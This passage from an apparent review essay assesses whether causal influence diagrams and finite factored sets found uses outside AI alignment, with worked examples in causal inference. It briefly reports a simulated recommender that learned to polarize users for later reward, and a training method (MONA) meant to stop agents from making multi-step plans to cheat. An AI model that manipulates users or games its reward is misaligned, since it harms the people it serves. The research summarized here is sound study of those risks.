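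The formalism's own developers applied it to economic regulation in a case study on insurance pricing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority includes informal chains of cause and effect in its analyses of proposed rules, and the case study offers a formal version of these chains.

### Agents that must have a model of the world

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt used causal influence diagrams to study the more abstract question of whether an agent that copes well with changes in its environment must have learned how the environment works.

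An experimenter could estimate an unknown cure rate by watching which treatment an agent chooses. Suppose treatment A cures every patient with a certain hidden condition and nobody else, while treatment B cures an unknown share *b* of patients, whether or not they have the condition. The experimenter varies the probability α of the condition, tells the agent each value and records its choice. An optimal agent chooses A when α is above *b* and B when it is below, so if it switches at α = 0.3, *b* is 0.3. If *b* is 0.3 but the agent may lose up to 2 percentage points of cures by choosing badly, it may switch anywhere between 0.28 and 0.32, so the estimate is off by at most 0.02.

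The theorem generalizes this method. As Levine states it, the agent faces many local changes to its environment, some of which hide part of what it normally observes. It knows which change is in force, and its decision doesn't affect the variables that feed into utility. If its regret never exceeds δ, then for almost all diagrams that meet certain conditions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model is exact when δ is zero.

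In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and Abel proved a companion result for agents that can pursue many goals with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. An observer can estimate from their choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to the next. If an agent can handle goals with *n* steps, the error in these estimates shrinks like 1/√*n*, so four times as many steps halve it. An agent that considers only the immediate result of its actions doesn't need to learn these probabilities. Even an optimal agent doesn't need to know whether one variable causes another within the same time step, so adapting to new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to changed environments. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act at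 random or see only part of their environment.

The word "contain" in these titles overstates what the theorems prove. According to Levine, the 2024 theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a model from the agent's behavior, but not how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally. The reconstruction also needs unlimited exact answers from the agent, and he leaves open how many experiments it would take in practice. The results are important for the theory of agents, but they aren't outside uses because the formalism started in that field. The 2025 theorem doesn't use influence diagrams.

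### Who uses the criteria, and who only draws the diagrams

The clearest independent users of causal influence diagrams work on recommender systems. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) examined systems that learn which media posts keep people engaged over time. Their diagram includes a user's hidden opinions, because two students may click on the same articles for different reasons, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. A recommendation can change these opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore later rewards, so the diagram has a path from a decision through the user's opinions to a utility.

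Kasirzadeh and Evans use the formalism's theory as well as its diagrams. They apply its concept of an instrumental goal and argue from the diagram that existing remedies for similar problems won't stop a recommender from manipulating its users. In a separate simulation, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more often. However, this work is still close to alignment, since its first listed keyword is "AI Safety" and a content recommender was already one of Everitt and colleagues' main examples. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) presents the formalism with the same recommender example and cites the simulation.

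Other researchers have used the diagrams without the incentive criteria. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) builds on Hammond and colleagues' work to model military deterrence. Its diagrams separate a country's capabilities from the messages it chooses to send, and treat the adversary's response as a decision too. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) shows how to construct an influence diagram from a causal graph by adding a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own. This method is close to the origins of influence diagrams in decision analysis, and could as easily follow from Heckerman and Shachter's work as from DeepMind's.

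Researchers in the neighboring field of incentive-aware machine learning study people who change their behavior to get a better decision from an algorithm, for instance by improving their skills or by gaming a test. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) credits Miller and colleagues (2020) with introducing causal graphs to the field. Miller and colleagues showed that rewarding improvement without rewarding gaming is equivalent to determining which features cause the outcome. They analyzed the incentives of the people affected by the algorithm, whereas Everitt and colleagues analyze the incentives of the algorithm itself.

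Researchers use the criteria most directly within alignment. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method meant to stop an agent from making multi-step plans to cheat. It uses the instrumental control criterion as a lemma to prove that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on states after the current step, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the same concept to protect parts of the world that an agent shouldn't try to influence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to define the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

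### How the case does on the four questions

In 2019, the developers of causal influence diagrams already treated fairness as one of the formalism's two main applications, and later work carried out that plan.

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, two of the formalism's main developers, produced the most substantial fairness results with Carolyn Ashurst and Silvia Chiappa. Chiappa had already published on causal approaches to fairness, but she also worked at DeepMind and had commented on the 2019 paper. Kasirzadeh and Evans are more independent, but their concern was close to alignment. There may be other users in law and economics.

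The formalism can do some things that older tools could not, though fewer than its size suggests. Decision analysts had defined the value of information and the value of control decades earlier, and knew by 1998 that the information criterion was sound. Junzhe Zhang, Sanghack Lee, Elias Bareinboim and others independently proved in 2020 that it was also complete. In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had used influence diagrams to define which outcomes a person intends, a concept close to the instrumental control incentive, although Everitt and colleagues consider their definition incomplete. The response incentive is more distinctive. Earlier graphical tests could show that a predictor might be unfair, but the test for response incentives also accounts for the predictor's incentive to be unfair. Ashurst and colleagues adapted the proof of this test for their main theorem.

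People outside alignment had clearly posed the problem. The Berkeley dispute dates from the 1970s, and Kusner and colleagues published their definition two years before the first paper on causal influence diagrams. In 2019, Tianlu Wang and colleagues noticed that image classifiers can amplify gender differences even when the labels are balanced. Ashurst and colleagues contributed to fairness research by explaining when such amplification can arise, but the formalism's developers had set out to make that contribution.

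## Finite factored sets as a method for inferring time order

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and helped develop logical induction, introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as an attempt to infer time order without choosing the variables in advance. Causal influence diagrams and most methods for recovering a causal graph from data need variables that somebody has already chosen. Finite factored sets start instead with a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and the aim is to work out which variables are basic and which come first.

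### Doing without given variables

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) credits Judea Pearl with showing how to infer time order from statistics, but points out that Pearl's methods also require a division of the world into variables as input. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason carefully and still go wrong because the variables are wrong.

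One could instead consider every variable that can be defined on the outcomes. Even four outcomes have 15, and many of these are functions of one another. Causal graphs handle such variables badly, as *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows with an example about an average. Suppose you have readings from several thermometers, their mean, and a later report of the mean with some random error. If you know the mean, the separate readings don't help you predict the report. If you know the readings, you also know the mean, so the mean doesn't help either. But the readings and the mean together do help. In a causal graph, d-separations that match the first two facts would imply that the report is independent of the readings and the mean together, so no graph fits. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl extended d-separation to deterministic variables in 1990, but their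 version doesn't cover this case.

Garrabrant's other motive concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Daniel Filan, host of the alignment research podcast AXRP, brought up the game of Go in the episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. A player predicts what will follow a move, the prediction influences the move, and the move influences what follows. If we treat the prediction as a simplified copy of the real outcome and draw an arrow from the outcome to the prediction, we get a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. Garrabrant answers that a coarse description never comes later than a detailed description of the same thing, so the prediction can come before the move and the full outcome after it.

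### Four outcomes and their factorizations

The definitions are easiest to follow on the set of two-bit strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A *partition* divides the outcomes into nonempty groups that don't overlap. Every variable corresponds to a partition, because it groups together the outcomes on which it has the same value. Three partitions matter here:

- X, the first bit, has the groups {00, 01} and {10, 11}.
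- Y, the second bit, has the groups {00, 10} and {01, 11}.
- V, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, has the groups {00, 11} and {01, 10}.

A *factorization* is a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that whichever group is chosen from each partition, the chosen groups share exactly one outcome. X and Y form a factorization, as do X and V, and Y and V. X and V work because the first bit and whether the second bit differs from it determine the whole string. The only other factorization is trivial, and consists of the single partition that puts every outcome in its own group. X, Y and V together don't form a factorization, because no string has a first bit of 0, a second bit of 0 and bits that differ.

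A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. The members of the factorization are called *factors*, and Garrabrant thinks of them as independent sources of randomness.

The number of factorizations of a set grows quickly but irregularly with its size. A set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization, while a 6-element set has 61 and a 24-element set has about 4.5 × 10²¹. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't list these numbers, and he and his helpers added them in April 2021.

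### History, order and the fundamental theorem

Suppose the factors are X and V. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. X has the history {X}, and V has the history {V}. Y has the history {X, V}, since we need to know both the first bit and whether the second differs from it. Two more definitions follow:

- Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. Here X and V are orthogonal, but X and Y aren't.
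- One variable is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and *strictly before* if the other history is also larger. Here X and V are both strictly before Y.

Garrabrant and coauthors (2024) explain "before" by imagining that the factors become known one at a time. X comes before Y in the sense that, whatever the sequence, X is known by the time Y is. This order of dependence may differ from the order in which someone recorded the bits X and Y.

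Conditioning on an event complicates the definition of history because it can link factors that were independent. Suppose the factors are two bits, X and Y, like separate coin tosses, and we learn that they match, so only 00 and 11 remain. X still determines its own value, but combining the X of one remaining outcome with the Y of the other gives 01 or 10, which we have ruled out. The definition therefore has a second requirement. The history of a variable given an event is the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within the event and lets us swap their values between any two outcomes in the event without leaving it. Given that the bits match, X and Y each have the history {X, Y}.

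Two variables are *conditionally orthogonal* given a third if, for every value of the third, their histories share no factor. X and Y are therefore orthogonal, but not given V. Conditional orthogonality corresponds to d-separation in causal graphs.

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects these definitions with probability:

Two variables are orthogonal given a third if and only if they are independent given the third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

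The words "in every distribution" are essential. Return to the factors X and V, and let *p* be the probability that X is 1 and *q* the probability that V is 1. X and Y are both 1 with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and Y is 1 with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. Setting the first equal to *p* times the second, as independence requires, gives

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*q*) = 0.

If X can take both values, this holds only when *q* is 1/2. X and Y are therefore independent in some distributions but not all, as the theorem implies for variables whose histories overlap.

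The general proof also writes independence as an equation between polynomials. If the equation holds for every choice of probabilities, the two polynomials must be identical. Garrabrant then factors them completely and shows that they can be identical only if the histories don't overlap.

### An order from four probabilities

To infer time order, we reverse this reasoning. We observe which variables are independent, assume that each independence reflects an orthogonality, and ask what all the factored sets that fit have in common. Suppose the data give these probabilities:

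| X | Y | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

X and V are each 1 with probability 0.9, and both are 1 with probability 0.81. Since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81, X and V are independent. Y is 1 with probability 0.18, so if X and Y were independent, both would be 1 with probability 0.162. They are both 1 with probability 0.09, so X and Y are dependent.

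A causal graph that contains only X and Y gives no direction, because X → Y and Y → X can both produce any probabilities for two variables. With factored sets, four steps are enough:

1. Y and V together determine X, so each factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of V.
2. X and V are independent, so we assume that their histories have no factor in common. The whole history of X must then be in the history of Y.
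3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning the whole history of V is also in the history of Y.
4. V isn't constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of Y but not in that of X.

X is therefore strictly before Y. The argument applies to every factored set that fits the data, including those where X and V are not themselves the factors and those where hidden factors affect the outcomes.

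Someone who thought of adding V to the causal graph could reach a similar conclusion. If there are no hidden common causes, X → Y ← V is the only graph that forces X and V to be independent and forces no other independence. Factored sets remove the need to think of V in advance, because it is one of the 15 variables that the outcomes already define.

Garrabrant also gives an example with three bits. The first two are as before. The third bit, Z, depends on both X and V, but is independent of each of them once we know Y, and Y doesn't fully determine Z. These conditions imply that X is before Y and Y is before Z. To prove that the conditions are consistent, he constructs a factored set with 12 elements, although three bits have only eight possible combinations. Its third factor has three values, which set Z to 0, set it to 1, or make it copy Y.

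He suggests that the same reasoning can show which concepts are basic. In an example adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Its number and whether it is "bleen", meaning a blue 0 or a green 1, describe it as completely as its number and color do. But "bleen" depends on two sources of randomness, while color depends on only one. This partly explains why color seems the better concept, provided that the difference can be inferred from the probabilities.

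### Independence by coincidence

The inference depends on the assumption that no observed independence is a coincidence. The table is consistent with a process that sets Y first, then sets X to 1 about 98.8% of the time if Y is 0 and half the time if Y is 1. But those two percentages would have to be just right for X and V to be independent.

Garrabrant and his coauthors (2024) show that such coincidences are rare in a precise sense. If an independence holds throughout even a small region of the possible distributions, it holds in all of them. Coincidental independences therefore occur only on thin surfaces, such as the one where *q* is exactly 1/2.

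Real processes are often on those surfaces. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin X and writes down the result Y, with a 10% chance of error. The error, V, is independent of X, so X is before Y. But Y is 1 and wrong with probability 0.05, which is 0.5 × 0.1, so V is also independent of Y. The same four steps then imply that Y is before X, so no factored set fits both independences. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, V would depend on Y and the contradiction would disappear.

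Garrabrant acknowledges the closely related problem that his theory cannot reasonably handle four equally likely outcomes. He had hoped to infer causal relations among mathematical statements from the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to them, where he expects such uniform distributions to be common.

In other cases, people arrange the coincidence on purpose. Garrabrant and colleagues describe encrypting a message by combining it with a string of random bits. The encrypted text is independent of the message only because the bits are perfectly uniform, which makes the code secure. By their definition, the text still depends on the message, because the two share a source of randomness. This sensibly describes how the text was produced, but someone who saw only the data would infer the wrong structure.

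With limited data, a test can also miss a real dependence. Out of 1,000 records with the probabilities in the table, about 100 have X = 0. Among those, the share with V = 1 has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the true share differed by 3 points from the share among records with X = 1, a test would usually miss it, and we would wrongly treat V as independent of X. The 2021 theory takes the list of independences as given and doesn't address how to get one from a sample.

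### The same verdict in 2009

Statisticians and machine learning researchers had already found ways to infer a direction from two variables. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, look for a function *f* and a noise variable N such that

Y = *f*(X) + N, with N independent of X.

If the data fit such a model from X to Y but not from Y to X, the conclusion is that X causes Y. If both directions fit or neither does, the method gives no conclusion. One version of the method handles variables that wrap around, such as the months of the year, including variables with two values, where 1 + 1 = 0.

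In the two-bit example, taking *f*(X) = X makes N equal to 1 exactly when the bits differ. N is therefore V, and testing whether the noise is independent of X is the same test that Garrabrant's argument uses. The model fits from X to Y. In the other direction the noise is V again, but V isn't independent of Y, since both are 1 with probability 0.09 rather than the 0.162 that independence would require. No other choice of *f* makes the noise independent of Y. Peters and colleagues' rule, which predates the paper on factored sets by twelve years, therefore gives X → Y.

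Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, express the same test as an equation. Write P(*x*, *y*) for the probability of each pair. A model with additive noise from X to Y requires

P(0,0) · P(1,0) = P(0,1) · P(1,1).

Both sides are 0.0081 here. The equation for the opposite direction is P(0,0) · P(0,1) = P(1,0) · P(1,1), which fails because its sides are 0.0009 and 0.0729.

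Lee and Spekkens go well beyond additive noise. For two binary variables, they allow any number of hidden causes that act in any way, and they use computer algebra to derive the equations and inequalities that each type of causal structure imposes. They catalogued every type that up to four hidden binary causes can produce. Garrabrant proposed much the same idea as future work in 2021, though Lee and Spekkens had already put it into practice for the smallest case. Garrabrant's idea was that a factored set with few factors can produce only a thin surface of distributions, which might reveal the order of variables even if none are independent.

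The additive-noise method also came with an algorithm that adjusts *f* one value at a time to make the noise look as independent as possible. In one simulation with about 11 billion possible functions, it found the right one after checking around 100. Peters and colleagues also simulated 3,000 models with wrap-around variables, drawing 2,000 data points from each. The method found the right direction about 95% of the time and drew no conclusion in the remaining cases.

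Their results on real data were less clear. They used measurements of abalone, a kind of sea snail, and assumed that sex influences size rather than the reverse. With 1,000 animals, the method found this direction for length, diameter and height. In the full set of about 4,200, the data eventually contradicted the model in both directions, though much more slowly in the assumed one. For month and temperature in a German town, 1,000 days of data were enough to reject both directions. Methods that require exact independence, including factored sets, will tend to fail in this way as measurements accumulate, because no simple model is exactly true.

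Researchers have kept developing the older approach. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) extends the continuous-variable method from pairs of variables to whole causal graphs. *Information-Theoretic Approximation to Causal Models* (2020) cites the 2011 journal version of Peters and colleagues' paper and several later methods for discrete data, including one based on finding the shortest description of the data.

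### What the new theory adds, and what it lacks

Garrabrant's argument works for any V that is independent of X, as long as Y and V determine X, and X and Y determine V. Because it doesn't depend on addition, it also covers categories with no natural order or arithmetic, although Peters and colleagues could handle some of these by imposing a cycle on them.

The two methods can also reach different conclusions. Suppose a day's temperature is the typical temperature for the month plus independent noise, and April and October have the same typical temperature. Peters and colleagues would look for an arrow from month to temperature. In the factored-set argument, only the typical temperature comes before the actual one, because knowing the actual temperature and the noise isn't enough to tell April from October. A cause can include details that are irrelevant to its effect, and those details need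 not be in the effect's history.

A more important difference is that factored sets can represent any finite number of discrete variables and everything one can calculate from them, and use conditional independences among all of these at once. The additive-noise method for discrete data handles only pairs of variables, though Peters and colleagues thought it would be straightforward to extend in practice.

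This generality greatly increases the number of independence tests. Two variables with four values each have 16 joint outcomes, which can be partitioned in about 10.5 billion ways. Nobody could test all of these partitions for independence, and with so many tests, chance alone would produce many apparent independences and dependences.

Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm can always determine if a given order follows from a list of independences. If a search for factored sets that fit the list but have a different order finds none, a larger one might still exist, and he had no upper limit on the size one would need to check. He also had no efficient method for finding an order or ruling one out.

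The theory also covers only finite sets. In an infinite sequence of independent coin tosses, the events "all heads" and "all tails" both depend on every coin, so they should not count as orthogonal. But whatever the coins' biases, at least one of the events has probability zero, which automatically makes the two independent. The fundamental theorem therefore fails. Garrabrant conjectured that it still holds for a finite number of factors that each have infinitely many values. Progress on infinite sets would matter for his larger aims, which include continuous time and physics.

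### Factored space models

The 2024 paper restates the theory in the language of probability, under the name *factored space models*. Outcomes become points in a box with one axis for each factor, orthogonality becomes "structural independence", and the order of variables becomes "structural time". The sets are still finite. Garrabrant and colleagues give a more elegant proof of the fundamental theorem and show that this theorem extends the classic one about d-separation from the nodes of a graph to any functions of those nodes, such as a sum or an average.

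The proof translates causal graphs into factored spaces. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values that its direct causes can have. For the graph X → Y, where X and Y are bits, the factors are X, the value Y would have if X were 0, and the value Y would have if X were 1. Among the graph's own variables, structural independence is then equivalent to d-separation, and one variable is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other.

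In the two-bit example, the translation shows that factored sets can distinguish cases that a graph treats alike. V depends on all three factors, so under the graph X → Y, X and V can be independent only by coincidence. The factored set with factors X and V explains the independence and needs two probabilities instead of three. It is more specific than the arrow because it requires whatever makes Y differ from X to work the same way for both values of X.

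Other researchers had addressed parts of this problem. Work on causal abstraction uses a separate causal model for each level of description, such as the particles of a gas and its temperature, and then relates the models. Garrabrant and colleagues put all the levels into one model. They cite Lee and Spekkens for using independence between functions of variables, but note that that method covers only two binary variables. They don't cite Peters and colleagues' paper on discrete data, and Garrabrant's 2021 paper doesn't mention additive noise. He seems to have worked out his approach from Pearl's theory without drawing on this research.

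The 2024 paper brought new people to the theory. Matthias Mayer found the new proof, Magdalena Wache worked out the relation to causal graphs and wrote most of the text, and Leon Lang of the University of Amsterdam and Holger Dell of Goethe University Frankfurt also contributed. But they wrote it with Garrabrant, and four of the six authors, including Mayer and Wache, list MIRI as an affiliation.

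### Whether inferring time is an outside use

Inferring time order from statistics isn't an AI alignment problem, so in that sense any success with finite factored sets would be an outside use. It wouldn't be an unplanned use, because temporal inference was the formalism's stated purpose. It appears in the title of the 2021 paper, and the abstract doesn't mention AI.

The connection with agent foundations comes at the end of that paper, in a section Garrabrant describes as much more speculative than the rest. There he defines what it means for an agent to observe an event. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to the event, and if the event doesn't happen, the choice must make no difference to anything the agent cares about. He applies this to a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov in which someone tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he pays you only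 if he predicts you would have paid on tails. Even when you see tails, you haven't observed it in Garrabrant's sense, because your choice also affects what you would get on heads. This definition uses orthogonality but doesn't require inferring an order from data.

There is little record of independent users. Garrabrant is an author of both main papers, and neither applies the method to real data. Others may have done so since, or have taken up factorizations in combinatorics or category theory, so the two papers are better evidence of how the theory began than of how widely it was eventually used.

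On the third question, the strongest evidence is the theorem about derived variables, which solves a problem that the 1990 extension of d-separation left unsolved. The evidence for the inference method is weaker. A test from 2009 gives the same direction as that method in the simplest example, and the older test has an algorithm and a record on real data that anyone can check.

People outside the field had posed both problems well before 2021. Deterministic variables have also become more important in machine learning, where researchers try to recover causes, such as the positions of objects, from the pixels of an image. Garrabrant and colleagues name this as a setting where causal graphs are inadequate, so it is a natural place to look for independent users. But the 2021 and 2024 papers don't provide the version of the theory those researchers would need, which would have to find the relevant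 variables among an enormous number of candidates and tolerate approximate independence.
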